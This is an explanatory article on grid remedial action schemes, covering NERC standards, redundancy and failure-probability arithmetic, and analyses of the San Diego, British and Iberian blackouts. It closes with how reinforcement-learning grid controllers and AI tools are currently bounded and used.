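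UFLS and AGC tolerate failures better than a RAS does. A dead UFLS relay leaves one feeder connected. If a programme has 500 relays on equal feeders and each has a 1% chance of being dead, it loses about 1% of its load shedding on average. AGC can hold its last commands or suspend itself for a while, because the plants keep running. A RAS, by contrast, may depend on a single controller and get only one chance to act. NERC's standard therefore sets conditions that the grid must meet after a RAS has gone wrong, rather than prescribing one failure state for every RAS.

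### NERC's two tests

FERC's *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard* (2017) approved PRC-012-2, a standard meant to stop these schemes from introducing "unintentional or unacceptable reliability risks." The standard has no successor yet, and FERC still listed it as current in December 2025. NERC's August draft of the *Reliability Standards Development Plan 2027-2029* (2026) lists nine projects to finish before NERC changes how it writes standards, none of which would revise PRC-012.

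The first test covers failure to act. If one component of the scheme fails when the scheme should operate, the grid must still perform as well as the planning standards require for the contingency the scheme is meant to handle. NERC gives the example of a power plant that becomes unstable after a short circuit unless a RAS trips one of its units. If one failed relay can stop the RAS from tripping the unit, the scheme fails the test.

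The second test covers inadvertent operation, in which one component malfunctions and triggers the scheme when it isn't needed. The grid must remain stable without cascading failures, equipment must stay within its ratings, and voltages must stay within limits during and after the disturbance.

NERC exempts "limited impact" schemes from both tests because their errors cannot contribute to a wider collapse. Planners must still confirm at least every five years that each of these schemes qualifies as limited impact.

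The owner can pass each test either by showing that the grid would tolerate the error or by designing the scheme so that no single component can cause it. On the invented path, a false trip of all four units removes 1,000 MW, and the planners found in their studies that the largest acceptable loss is 1,200 MW. If the other conditions hold too, the scheme passes the second test without extra equipment. If the grid could tolerate a loss of only 900 MW, the owner would need a design in which no single faulty component could trip all four units.

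The first test is harder for this scheme to pass because tripping a fourth unit covers a stuck breaker but not a failed logic processor, which would leave all four units running. WECC therefore says the logic processing will usually have to be redundant.

The tests treat the two errors differently for schemes that guard against extreme events, which are so severe that the planning standards set no performance requirements for them. Such a scheme needs no redundancy to pass the first test, because it has no required performance to miss, but it still has to pass the second. This makes sense because the grid would have no protection against the extreme event without the scheme, whereas a false operation could cause trouble on an ordinary day. Henneberg and Erwin, who helped to draft the standard, say this difference encourages designers to add security features, such as two-of-three voting,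 to these schemes.

The second test is narrower than the original standard's, which applied to inadvertent operation in general. PRC-012-2 considers only inadvertent operation caused by a single component's malfunction. The change favors designs that no single fault can set off, but the test does not cover a false trip that requires two faults. It also does not cover errors in which every component works as intended, as when PacifiCorp's staff deactivated the Aeolus scheme before the Wyoming disturbance.

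### Designing for a lost signal or a dead controller

Many schemes send their trip commands over radio or fibre links, which can fail. If a power plant tripped whenever it lost its link, much as a railway signal shows stop when it fails, every brief radio fade would disconnect a generator from the grid. WECC and NERC instead want logic that prevents a lost or noisy channel from causing a false operation.

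In one common method, the transmitter sends a continuous guard tone and switches to a trip tone at a different frequency to trip the generator. The receiver trips the generator only if the guard tone stops and the trip tone arrives. If the link goes dead, the receiver gets neither tone, so it raises an alarm and leaves the generator running.

Similar mistakes are possible inside a substation. Designers sometimes use an auxiliary relay to copy the position of a breaker's contact to several devices. If that relay loses its power supply, it can drop into the position that means "breaker open". WECC therefore advises designers to wire the breaker's contact directly to the RAS where possible.

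With these precautions, a failed part that could have caused a false trip may instead keep the scheme from tripping when it should. If the link to a power plant is dead when lines 1 and 2 fail, the plant never receives the command. The owner can add a second link or, as with the stuck breaker, arm more generation or load than the scheme needs, so that enough still trips if one site fails to respond. WECC suggests deliberate over-tripping for load-shedding schemes that have only one link to each site.

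A second link helps only against failures it does not share with the first. Two microwave signals at different frequencies on one tower protect against a fade that affects one frequency, but not against the collapse of the tower. WECC nevertheless counts towers and antennas as "non-credible" points of failure because it assumes their owners maintain them properly. A fibre cable on another route would remove the dependence on that tower, but WECC acknowledges that separate fibre paths are too expensive in some places.

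The usual protection against failure of the controller itself is a complete second scheme with its own detectors, logic and trip circuits. Technicians can then repair or test one scheme while the other stays in service. The two schemes' outputs may differ, so WECC says redundant processors should at least raise an alarm when there is a mismatch, and operators should have standing orders for how to respond. A mismatch does not show which controller is wrong. Adding a third controller allows a majority vote, which works unless two of the controllers fail in the same way.

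### Reducing the flow so that the scheme is not needed

The closest equivalent to a red signal on a grid is a flow low enough that the scheme isn't needed. If operators reduce the flow on the invented path to 1,400 MW, the path can safely lose lines 1 and 2 with the RAS switched off. The Jim Bridger scheme has a failure state of this kind, in which the plant's output is cut to 1,300 MW.

NERC accepts manual adjustments as a backup for a failed component only if operators can complete them within the time the equipment's ratings allow. Operators could have enough time after a contingency if the threat is a line that takes several minutes to overheat. Where generators could fall out of step in a fraction of a second, operators have to reduce the flow before any line fails, so they need an alarm as soon as the scheme becomes unavailable.

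Cutting the flow on the invented path from 2,000 to 1,400 MW during an eight-hour repair means replacing up to 4,800 megawatt-hours with power from elsewhere. The owner of a duplicated scheme might prefer to keep the flow at 2,000 MW and rely on the half that still works. If lines 1 and 2 fail together once in five years, at a random hour, the chance that they fail during the repair is about 1 in 5,500. If the remaining half also has a 1% chance of not working, the chance that the lines fail during the repair and the scheme does nothing is about 1 in 550,000.

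Utilities disagree about whether to take this risk. According to WECC, some carry on normally with only one half of a scheme in service. Others do so only until they can switch in a third, standby system, or they lower the permitted flow. WECC allows both policies. The arithmetic supports carrying on, provided that whatever disabled the first half has not also affected the second.

### The chances of failing and of tripping wrongly

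Let p be the chance that a device fails to act when it should, and let q be the chance that it acts wrongly in a given period, such as a year. Assume first that the devices' faults are independent.

If either of two devices can trip the generator, both must fail before the scheme does, which has a chance of p². The chance that at least one of them causes a false trip is:

1 − (1 − q)² = 2q − q²

If both devices must agree, p and q change places.

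With three devices and a two-of-three vote, the scheme fails if two or three of them fail. There are three ways to choose the pair that fails, and in each case the third device works:

exactly two fail: 3 × p² × (1 − p)

all three fail: p³

total: **3p² − 2p³**

With p at 1%, the first line comes to 0.0297% and the second to 0.0001%, or 0.0298% in total. A false trip also requires two devices, so its chance follows the same formula with q in place of p.

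| Arrangement | Chance of failing to act | With p = 1% | Chance of acting wrongly | With q = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One device | p | 1% | q | 1% |
| Either of two can trip | p² | 0.01% | 2q − q² | 1.99% |
| Both of two must agree | 2p − p² | 1.99% | q² | 0.01% |
| Two of three must agree | 3p² − 2p³ | 0.03% | 3q² − 2q³ | 0.03% |

The calculation for false trips overstates the risk from brief faults. Two controllers that each produce one false signal a year, lasting a tenth of a second, will almost never produce them at the same moment. But a controller whose output is stuck on "trip" keeps voting to trip until somebody repairs it.

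If one of three voting controllers is dead, the other two must both vote to trip, and the chance of failing to act rises from 0.03% to 1.99%. If one is stuck on "trip", either of the others can complete the majority, so the chance of a false trip rises to 1.99% instead. Three controllers with an unnoticed fault can therefore be more likely to make one of these errors than a single healthy controller.

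p depends heavily on how long a fault stays hidden. NERC requires a functional test of each scheme at least every six years, or every twelve for limited impact schemes. If a component develops a hidden fault at a random time between tests six years apart, it stays out of action for three years on average. One such fault every 300 years would make p 1%. If an alarm revealed each fault at once and repairs took a week, the component could fail about once every two years for the same p. The 1% is only an illustration, since neither NERC's standard nor WECC's guide gives failure rates.

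Records of past operations may not reveal hidden faults either. Henneberg and Erwin explain that if one half of a redundant scheme fails to act but the other half produces a satisfactory result, the event does not count as an incorrect operation. This is a fair way to judge the scheme as a whole, but an owner who checked only whether the scheme had worked could miss that it had been one fault away from failing.

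WECC describes a western design that combines duplication with voting. RAS A has three programmable logic controllers (industrial computers) in a two-of-three vote, and RAS B has another three that vote separately. Each scheme has its own line meters for arming information, and its own breaker contacts and trip-coil sensors at both ends of the critical lines. WECC does not name the utility, but the Jim Bridger scheme has a similar arrangement. WECC says full redundancy is the rule for large, complex schemes, because wrong operations would be unacceptable and so much money depends on being able to schedule power over the lines.

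If either group of three can trip the generators, both groups must fail before the scheme does. With p at 1% and independent faults, the chance is:

0.0298% × 0.0298% = about 0.000009%

That is about 1 in 11 million. The chance of a false trip is about 0.06%, twice that of a single group, because either group can cause one. These figures cover only the controllers, and the first holds only if six similar computers never fail for the same reason.

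### When failures share a cause

Suppose one in ten of a controller's failures has a cause that disables every controller at once, such as a programming error, a wrong setting that an engineer copied to all of them, or the loss of a shared battery. Each controller still has a 1% chance of failing, but that now consists of a 0.1% chance of a shared failure and a 0.9% chance of a separate one.

For the two-of-three vote, the chance of failing to act becomes roughly:

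0.1% + 3 × (0.9%)² = about 0.12%

| Arrangement | Fails to act, no shared causes | Fails to act, one failure in ten shared | Fails to act, all failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One device | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two can trip | 0.01% | 0.11% | 1% |
| Both of two must agree | 1.99% | 1.89% | 1% |
| Two of three must agree | 0.03% | 0.12% | 1% |
| Two groups of three, either can trip | 0.000009% | 0.10% | 1% |

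If one failure in ten is shared by all the controllers, the six-controller scheme fails about once in 1,000 attempts instead of once in 11 million. It is then hardly more dependable than two ordinary controllers, although its voting still gives it far fewer false trips. Adding a third group of three would make almost no difference, because all the controllers would still fail together 0.1% of the time. If all failures are shared, six controllers are no better than one. Shared causes also reduce security: if one false trip in ten has a shared cause, the chance that a two-of-three vote trips wrongly rises from 0.03% to 0.12%.

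The two halves of a redundant scheme still share some parts. WECC lists several that utilities do not have to duplicate, including the station battery. For a single battery, the standards require only that each half have its own fused circuit and that the battery and its charger have an alarm. A blown fuse then disables one controller, but a dead battery disables both. Utilities increasingly install two batteries, especially at higher voltages.

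A modern relay can protect a line against short circuits and also run part of a RAS. Sharing the device saves money, but one faulty relay could then trip a healthy line and disable the scheme that should respond. WECC notes that unwanted operation of protective relays has been an important cause of major disturbances, and a RAS is the next line of defence. Routine work on the line protection could also disable the RAS by accident, so WECC asks for procedures that warn the operator before anyone tests or modifies a shared device.

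Shared causes also weaken the argument for running on one half of a scheme during repairs. If one failure in ten is shared, finding that one half has failed raises the chance that the other has failed too from 1% to about 11%. For the eight-hour repair on the invented path, the chance that the lines fail and the scheme does nothing rises from 1 in 550,000 to about 1 in 50,000. It is reasonable to carry on if the cause is a blown fuse on one side, but an unexplained fault is a reason to reduce the flow until somebody has checked the other half.

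Owners can reduce the shared fraction by using different equipment, software or data sources for the two halves. This costs more and gives engineers two designs to maintain. The halves will also disagree more often, as the two systems at Jim Bridger did when their meter readings differed slightly. Identical controllers with identical inputs agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. TenneT's controller had this weakness in January 2019, when it compared two copies of one frozen reading.

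Neither NERC's standard nor WECC's guide gives a figure for the real shared fraction, so one in ten is a guess. Even if only one failure in a hundred were shared, the six-controller scheme would fail about once in 10,000 attempts. An owner who claims one in 11 million would have to show that shared failures are rarer still, which is very hard to do by testing.

### Schemes that run in the control-centre computer

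The control centre's energy management system (EMS) already collects measurements and sends commands, so running a RAS in it can avoid the need for a separate network of detectors and controllers. WECC permits this for some problems but asks for more care than with most other uses of the EMS.

The need for speed rules out many of them. The EMS reads each substation only every two to four seconds, and WECC suggests allowing three to five times this scan time for the scheme to act, which is 12 to 20 seconds with a four-second scan. An overheating line or a slow voltage problem may allow that much time, but generators about to fall out of step do not.

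A large disturbance also puts an unusual load on the computer, because within minutes breakers open, voltages leave their normal range and operators start sending commands. WECC requires an EMS-based scheme to work correctly through all these events and alarms. It is especially doubtful here that the computer's failures are independent of the disturbance, because the event that requires the scheme to act may also overload it. A computer that works 99.9% of the time over a year could still be much less dependable during a large disturbance.

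On 14 August 2003, the day of a major blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada, an alarm server failed at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. The Register (2004) reported that a coding error let two processes write to the same data structure at the same time, and the corrupted data sent the alarm program into an infinite loop. Unprocessed events piled up and overwhelmed the server within half an hour, and the backup server that took over also failed.

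The alarm program stopped working properly at 14:14. According to NERC's technical analysis, *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, FirstEnergy's computer support staff still did not know this when the second server failed at 14:54. They knew only that the server's functions had stopped. FirstEnergy had no periodic check that the alarm program was still running. A second server protects against a broken machine, but a fault in the software or a backlog of data can stop both machines.

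FirstEnergy's failure shows how an EMS-based scheme could fail unnoticed, although it involved alarms rather than a RAS and so doesn't show how often such schemes fail. WECC also cites the 2003 blackout as a case in which the data reaching a control centre stopped updating. A RAS that relied on those data could keep calculating from old values and treat every line as still in service. For this reason, WECC says that even an otherwise acceptable EMS-based scheme may need a second scheme outside the EMS, which would use up much of the saving.

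A watchdog can catch some of these failures. The RAS program changes a counter every few seconds, and a separate device raises an alarm if the counter stops. The program can keep running on frozen measurements, so each substation also has to send a changing counter or a time stamp with its data. The alarm has to reach the operator by a route that bypasses the EMS. If the failure comes before the contingency, the operator can then reduce the flow.

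Maintenance is riskier too. A technician who disconnects a wire carrying a breaker's status to the EMS would normally cause only a wrong symbol on a screen. If a RAS uses that status as its trigger, the same action could disconnect a power plant. Functional tests are also harder to design, because engineers have to simulate a line failure on the computer that is running the real grid without tripping a real generator.

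## Blackouts that tested the limits of these schemes

NERC's two tests for a RAS cover the failure of one of its components. Such failures explain little of what the automatic schemes did in three large blackouts: the US Southwest in 2011, Great Britain in 2019, and Spain and Portugal in 2025. The schemes mostly responded to the conditions, and took the actions, that their engineers had specified. In Britain they helped, though less than they should have. In the Southwest they cut off a region that then lost power, and in Spain and Portugal they could not stop the collapse.

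### Great Britain, 9 August 2019

British engineers call their UFLS programme low frequency demand disconnection. According to Western Power Distribution, a local network company, the scheme disconnects nine fixed blocks of demand one after another as frequency falls. Together, the blocks cover at least 60% of the company's demand at the time of the national peak. The Grid Code, Britain's technical rulebook, sets the first block in England and Wales at about 5% of demand, with a threshold of 48.8 Hz.

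That first block operated on 9 August 2019. According to the UK government's *GB Power System* (2019), power stations initially lost about 2,100 MW of output, but the system operator held only 1,000 MW of fast response to cover such losses. Frequency fell through the legal limit of 49.5 Hz to 48.8 Hz, and the relays disconnected about 973 MW of demand, cutting off more than a million customers. Britain was using about 29,000 MW that afternoon, most of it in England and Wales, so a 5% block should have been well over 1,200 MW.

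The grid gained even less than 973 MW. About 600 MW of small generators on the local networks disconnected at the same time, so the net relief was:

973 MW − 600 MW = 373 MW

It is unclear from the government's account whether those generators were on the feeders that the relays opened or disconnected in some other way. The sum is the same either way, but the remedy is different. If the generators were on those feeders, engineers need to move the relays closer to customers, as the Victorian networks plan to do. If the generators tripped themselves, engineers need to change their protection settings.

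The position of the relays makes the first explanation plausible for at least part of the loss. Feizifar et al. (2023) explain in *Assessment of low frequency demand disconnection impact on network operability* that British relays are typically at grid supply points, the large substations where a local network takes power from the national one. One relay there disconnects a lot of demand, but also every generator connected below it, so the net demand removed can be less than planners expected. It can also be more than they expected when the small generators are producing little.

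Western Power Distribution's *Low Frequency Demand Disconnection* (2018), published 14 months before the event, had already examined whether the scheme still suited a network with so much local generation.

The relays worked, and frequency stopped falling after they disconnected one of nine blocks of demand. The scheme's weakness was that engineers had sized the blocks for peak national demand, so they fitted a summer afternoon badly. The scheme was also making up for failures elsewhere. In *An analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB transmission system*, MacIver et al. (2021) conclude that Britain could have avoided widespread disconnection if more of the response the operator had paid for had been delivered. They also find that small generators and protection systems operated improperly, which made the event significantly worse.

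E3C's official final report, *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019*, devotes a chapter and an annex to the load-shedding scheme. A later project, published by NESO, studied alternative designs, some for use within five years and others for the longer term.

### The US Southwest, 8 September 2011

The British scheme removed too little. An automatic scheme at the San Onofre nuclear plant, on the coast between Los Angeles and San Diego, had only one action, which was far too large for the conditions in which it operated.

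The scheme, which FERC (2012) calls the "Safety Net", monitored the current on Path 44, the group of 230 kV lines that carries power south from San Onofre to San Diego. When the current exceeded 8,000 amps, it opened the lines and separated San Diego from the grid to the north. Separating two areas can stop trouble in one from spreading to the other, but the area that was importing power loses that supply.

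The *San Diego Blackout Presentation* (2023) puts San Diego's load that afternoon at 4,300 MW, almost half of it imported. It was 30°C in San Diego and 45°C in Yuma, Arizona, and utilities had already begun taking equipment out of service for autumn maintenance.

Lines and transformers to the east of San Diego then failed one after another, and more of the region's power had to come down Path 44. After two transformers and a generator near Yuma were lost, the current stood at 7,800 amps, just 200 below the threshold. The last steps took less than half a minute:

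1. At 15:37:55, a line belonging to the Imperial Irrigation District (IID), a utility east of San Diego, tripped. The southern part of IID's network now drew all its power from San Diego's system through one connection, the S Line.
2. A RAS that protected the S Line from overload tripped generation at Imperial Valley. San Diego had to replace that power from the north, so the load on Path 44 increased.
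3. The same RAS then opened the S Line and cut IID off from San Diego.
4. The current on Path 44 passed 8,000 amps and reached as much as 9,500. The San Onofre scheme opened the lines.

The separation created an island of San Diego, the Mexican state of Baja California and the Yuma area. Its shortage can be estimated from the threshold. At normal voltage, 8,000 amps on 230 kV lines corresponds to:

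√3 × 230 kV × 8,000 A = about 3,200 megavolt-amperes

If nearly all of that was useful power, the island lost up to 3,200 MW. Voltages had dropped by then, so the true figure was probably lower. FERC reported load losses of 4,293, 2,150 and 389 MW in the three areas, about 6,800 MW in total, so the shortage was as much as 47% of the island's load. In a later standard, NERC asked planners to design load shedding for shortages of up to 25%. Relays in the region did shed load, but San Diego still lost nearly all of its load. Both San Onofre reactors also shut down, although the scheme had no command to trip them.

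The disturbance lasted 11 minutes and left about 2.7 million customers without power, according to the *FERC/NERC Staff Report on the September 8, 2011 Blackout* (2012).

The equipment did what its owners had set it to do, but there were gaps in what people had studied and knew. According to the *San Diego Blackout Presentation*, the two critical issues were that nobody had accounted for outages in neighbouring areas and nobody was monitoring the San Onofre scheme. WECC, then responsible for overseeing the whole western grid, and the California grid operator did not know the scheme existed. Their operators could not have recognised 7,800 amps as a warning because they did not know about the 8,000-amp threshold.

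With that knowledge, an operator might have kept 3,700 MW of San Diego's load supplied by disconnecting the other 600 MW by hand. Holding a peak of 9,500 amps below 8,000 means removing 1,500 amps, or roughly 600 MW at normal voltage. This estimate is crude because it ignores the low voltage and whatever would have failed next. The operator would also have had only a few minutes to decide.

The RAS on the S Line shows the same weakness on a smaller scale. Tripping generation at Imperial Valley was a reasonable way to protect the S Line, but it shifted the problem to a path where another scheme was about to act. A reviewer reading either scheme's rule alone would have found nothing wrong with it.

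### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

San Diego's island was short of power, the problem load shedding is meant to correct, but the Iberian blackout began with voltage that was too high.

Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which moves back and forth between pieces of equipment in every cycle and does no useful work. Engineers measure it in megavars (Mvar). Equipment that produces it raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it, including most customers' machines, lowers the voltage. A transmission line does both, producing a roughly constant amount and absorbing an amount that grows with the square of the current (Bialek, 2026, *Iberian blackout*).

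Suppose a line always produces 200 Mvar, and absorbs 200 Mvar when it carries 1,000 amps, so the two cancel. At 500 amps it absorbs only a quarter as much, 50 Mvar, and the remaining 150 Mvar pushes voltage up. A lightly loaded grid therefore tends towards high voltage.

Spain's grid became more lightly loaded in the half hour before the blackout. Power and voltage oscillated in two episodes, at 12:03 and 12:19. Red Eléctrica, which operates Spain's transmission grid, traces the first to a solar plant in Badajoz in *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025). It reports that its operators responded by reconnecting 400 kV lines and cutting exports to France and Portugal. They also switched off some reactors, the coils that absorb reactive power, because the oscillations had pulled voltage down. The oscillations died out, but all these measures tended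 to raise voltage.

Spain's rules required wind and solar plants to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. When a plant reduced its output or tripped, it absorbed less, so voltage rose further and pushed other plants closer to tripping.

The grid had almost no margin for such a rise. The 400 kV network could operate at up to 435 kV, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. According to the trade magazine POWER's summary of the investigating panel's findings, some plants' protection was set below the required level or tripped without delay.

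The panel had 49 members from grid operators and regulators. Its briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), lists three large losses of generation in south-west Spain: 355 MW at 12:32:57, 727 MW at 12:33:16 and 928 MW a second later. Smaller plants had also tripped or reduced output. By 12:33:19, frequency was falling and the peninsula was losing synchronism with the rest of the European grid.

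Only then did load shedding begin. The scheme could first disconnect pumps at hydroelectric stations, which use power to move water uphill, and then six stages of customers, the last at 48.0 Hz. The Government of Spain's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee* (2025) gives the times:

| Time | Frequency | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12:33:20.24 | 49.48 Hz | The first pumps disconnect |
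| 12:33:20.50 | 49.30 Hz | The second group of pumps, 588 MW, reaches its threshold |
| 12:33:20.76 | 48.80 Hz | Threshold of the second customer stage |
| 12:33:21.00 | 48.60 Hz | Threshold of the third customer stage |
| 12:33:21.82 | 48.20 Hz | Threshold of the fifth customer stage |
| 12:33:22.04 | 48.00 Hz | Threshold of the sixth and last customer stage |
| 12:33:22.70 | 47.79 Hz | Another power plant trips |
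| 12:33:23.52 | 46.15 Hz | Another plant trips, well below the 47.5 Hz that plants must withstand |

Frequency fell through all of the scheme's thresholds in less than two seconds. Pumps made up 2,037 MW of the scheme's load, and large customers on the transmission grid made up another 1,402.5 MW by the third stage, for a total of about 3,440 MW, not counting customers on the local networks. The three large losses of generation totaled about 2,010 MW, so the amount of load the scheme could disconnect was not obviously too small for the shortage that started the fall.

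By the time load shedding began, the shortage was changing faster than the relays could follow. At 12:33:19.62, Spain was importing 3,807 MW from France. The two grids then fell out of step, and 0.9 seconds later Spain was exporting 5,587 MW, a swing of about 9,400 MW. Frequency fell from 49.3 to 48.8 Hz at nearly 2 Hz per second, then from 48.8 to 48.0 Hz at about a third of that rate. Load shedding presumably helped slow the fall, but so did the shrinking exports.

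Two other automatic arrangements took power away from the peninsula while its relays were acting to prevent a blackout. Morocco was sending Spain 314 MW when the second of its two lines opened at 49.31 Hz. According to POWER, underfrequency protection disconnected the link. That made sense for Morocco but enlarged Spain's shortage. Half an hour earlier, operators had set the direct-current link to France to hold a fixed power regardless of frequency, in order to damp the oscillations. The link therefore kept exporting about 1,000 MW until voltage collapsed at its Spanish end. That export alone cancelled nearly half the relief from the pumps.

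### What shedding load did to the voltage

Disconnecting customers corrects low frequency but raises voltage, because their machines stop absorbing reactive power. The lines that supplied them carry less current, so those lines absorb less reactive power too. In the blackout in Spain, voltage was too high before the first relay acted.

Bialek describes the result as a circle in which shedding load raised voltage, the higher voltage tripped more generators, and losing those generators lowered frequency and caused more shedding. ENTSO-E's diagram of causes also includes a further loss of reactive power absorption by both load and generators. The government's timeline is consistent with this. At 12:33:22.33, after frequency had passed the last threshold, the voltage at one plant's connection was 465 kV. Less than a second later, a line tripped at 485 kV.

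This does not prove that the country would have been better off without load shedding. Generators were tripping on high voltage before any customer lost power, and each of those trips also raised the voltage. Once the peninsula fell out of step with France, it also needed load shedding to have any chance of surviving alone. The physics of Bialek's circle is sound, but the published figures do not separate the effect of the relays from the effect of the generators.

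Solar power on the disconnected feeders may have weakened the scheme further, as small generators did in Britain. It was a sunny midday in April, so some feeders must have been carrying a lot of solar power. Red Eléctrica (2025) said in a press statement that load shedding on the transmission grid had activated correctly, but that the company had too little information to judge how the local networks had performed.

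The panel also found, according to POWER, that both countries' load-shedding plans had worked as the rules required but were "not sufficiently equipped to prevent a fast, overvoltage-induced cascading collapse". Their designers had prepared mainly for generation shortages. A relay that measures only frequency opens its feeder at 48.8 Hz whether the local voltage is 380 kV or 480 kV.

Europe's rules for classifying incidents are based on similar expectations. They count high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds. During the 2025 blackout, the first of this kind in Europe, voltage in Spain was above 110% of normal for 16 seconds. The panel's classification, reproduced in the blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026), therefore includes no overvoltage violation in Spain.

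UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the panel's conclusion that even much higher inertia would not have kept Spain synchronised with the rest of Europe, although some commentators blamed a lack of inertia. *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026) separates the event into an early stage of local voltage failures and a later stage of frequency failures that spread more widely. Inertia and UFLS matter mainly in the later stage.

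More capacity to absorb reactive power might have stopped the cascade, according to the panel's simulations. At 12:32, only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and operators had to switch on the rest by hand. The first large loss came 57 seconds later. Operators had also chosen a conventional power plant to help control voltage, but it needed an hour and a half to start.

This complicates any argument for keeping people in charge of such decisions. The load-shedding relays acted automatically but could only partly address the problem. The reactors could address it directly but had no automatic trigger. An automatic reactor scheme would also have needed limits, because it might have switched reactors on during the earlier oscillations, when voltage was swinging low. ENTSO-E recommends modernising load-shedding and other defence plans to account for fast voltage changes.

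Responsibility remains in dispute. Red Eléctrica puts much of the blame on conventional plants that did not control voltage as the rules required. The panel, which did not assign liability, found that several of these plants had fallen short, but also that the rules set no clear standard for how they should respond to changing voltage and no financial penalty for failing. Bialek reports that in April 2026 Spain's energy regulator opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica for alleged "very serious" infringements and against power companies for alleged "serious" ones.

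### How investigators could tell what had happened

In all three events, fixed limits did at least allow investigators to work out what each scheme had done and why.

In Britain, the first block of demand was disconnected when frequency fell to its threshold of 48.8 Hz. National Grid ESO published its *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019) four weeks after the event, and the *Appendices to the Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019) include a simulation of the whole disturbance. In the US Southwest, the San Onofre scheme acted when current reached its threshold of 8,000 amps, and had not acted a little earlier at 7,800 amps.

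The Spanish committee used the settings to fill a gap in its evidence, since it had no complete record from the local networks. Frequency began to fall more slowly at 12:33:22.14, a tenth of a second after it passed the last stage's threshold, and the slower fall lasted about half a second. The committee concluded that this was compatible with that stage opening. If the relays had been setting their own thresholds from moment to moment, the committee could have inferred much less from the same change in the curve.

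The least certain part of the account concerns equipment that nobody could observe. Red Eléctrica could only infer from a rise in demand at the substations above the local networks that nearly 700 MW of small generation had disappeared from them after the second oscillation. Another 208 MW of small wind and solar plants reduced output or disconnected in the final minute for unknown reasons. pv magazine reports that missing fault records prevented the panel from finding the cause of some disconnections.

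Many of those small plants also had simple, fixed protection settings, so limits alone were not enough to reconstruct what happened. Investigators also needed to know the settings and have accurately timed measurements. Even with both, the Iberian investigation took almost eleven months, and its final report runs to 472 pages. A good reconstruction doesn't help the customers who already lost power, and it helps prevent another blackout only if somebody acts on it. In Britain, engineers had raised doubts about the scheme before the event.

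### How often remedial action schemes go wrong

Three blackouts are a poor guide to how schemes usually perform, because investigators write reports about collapses but seldom about schemes that worked. A failure rate would be more useful, but North America appears to have no official one for RAS.

NERC collects misoperation rates for ordinary protection systems, the relays that clear short circuits. Its *Standard PRC-004-3* left out RAS misoperations "due to their inherent complexities" and deferred them to a second phase of the project. The later *PRC-004-6* still excludes them. The West once had a regional standard that covered both RAS and ordinary protection systems, but NERC and WECC's *NERC Petition for PRC-004-WECC-2 Retirement* asked FERC for permission to retire it.

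The nearest available figure is for those ordinary protection systems. WECC gives a misoperation rate of 4.55% in the West in 2024, the lowest in five years. Its *2024 Misoperations Report* defines the rate as misoperations divided by protection system operations. The rate combines failures to act with unwanted trips, so it doesn't measure the probability of either one.

It would also be a doubtful estimate for a RAS. A scheme spread over several sites can fail in more ways than a line relay, but large schemes usually have duplicate controllers and undergo thorough review.

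The causes of these misoperations may apply to RAS better than the rate does. Incorrect settings accounted for 41% of the western misoperations, and relay failures or malfunctions for 14%. Redundant controllers can share a wrong setting. If RAS have a similar mix of causes, the fraction of failures that redundant controllers share could be well above the one in ten assumed in the earlier example.

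A single owner cannot settle the question by waiting. Suppose a scheme operates once every five years and has worked correctly ten times in a row, which takes half a century. A scheme that failed 26% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of producing that record:

0.74¹⁰ = about 0.05

The industry could estimate the failure rate much sooner by pooling the records of many schemes. A hundred correct operations in a row would make a failure rate above about 3% unlikely, provided the schemes were similar enough to count together. North America has more than 500 schemes, and each operates every few years, so the industry could collect records of a hundred operations within a year or two.

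## How learned grid controllers are bounded today

A controller trained by reinforcement learning has no single setting, like the San Onofre scheme's 8,000 amps, that investigators could look up. In training, a program called an agent observes a simulated grid, chooses an action and receives a score called the reward. Over many thousands of attempts, the training software adjusts a neural network so that actions followed by high total rewards become more likely. The finished network is the agent's policy, which maps measurements to actions.

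*PowRL* (Chauhan, Baranwal and Basumatary, 2022) uses a typical reward, which depends on ρ, the loading of the busiest line as a share of its limit. At each step the agent earns 2 − ρ if ρ is below 0.95 and 2 − 2ρ otherwise, so the reward falls from 1.06 at 94% loading to 0.08 at 96%. The agent also earns 500 for completing the whole run and loses 300 for a blackout.

A penalty like this makes blackouts rarer in training, but it doesn't block any action once the agent is in service. In a situation that was rare in training, the network may still select a harmful action. Designers therefore put limits around the network, most of which resemble those on conventional schemes.

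### Advice on real grids, control in simulation

On real grids, most of the AI tools that operators describe give advice. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, presents software that recommends changes to the grid's layout to relieve overloads expected the next day. TenneT has the software in its control room. According to *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, from Delft University of Technology, it is among the first AI-based tools to reach a control room, and these tools still only assist the operator.

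NESO counted 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States whose software for optimising network layout was partly developed and operational, but it judged the technology to be at an early stage. In *Network Topology Optimisation*, NESO envisages a tool that control room staff would use daily. In Texas, ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists two current uses of machine learning, neither of which controls the grid: forecasting battery charge and the demand of large flexible customers, and detecting unusual market prices.

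The Swiss grid operator has gone further by letting an AI tool act without a person approving each command. Swissgrid (2026) reports that the tool determines how much control energy the grid needs (power that plants supply at short notice to correct imbalances), picks the cheapest offers and activates them automatically. Operators regularly check the results. The tool's action set is in effect the list of offers that plants have submitted. "AI" is a loose label here, since a program could learn to forecast the need and still choose the offers by ordinary optimisation.

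Agents that rearrange the grid by themselves run mostly in simulation. Researchers usually train and test them in Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from the French transmission operator RTE, which has used it in a series of competitions.

### What a Grid2Op agent does

A Grid2Op agent receives the state of the grid every five simulated minutes. It can switch lines or change the output of generators, but it mainly works by changing the connections inside substations. Each substation has two busbars, metal bars to which lines, generators and customers connect. If everything is on one bar, the substation is a single junction. Moving some connections to the other bar splits it into two junctions, which changes the routes power takes.

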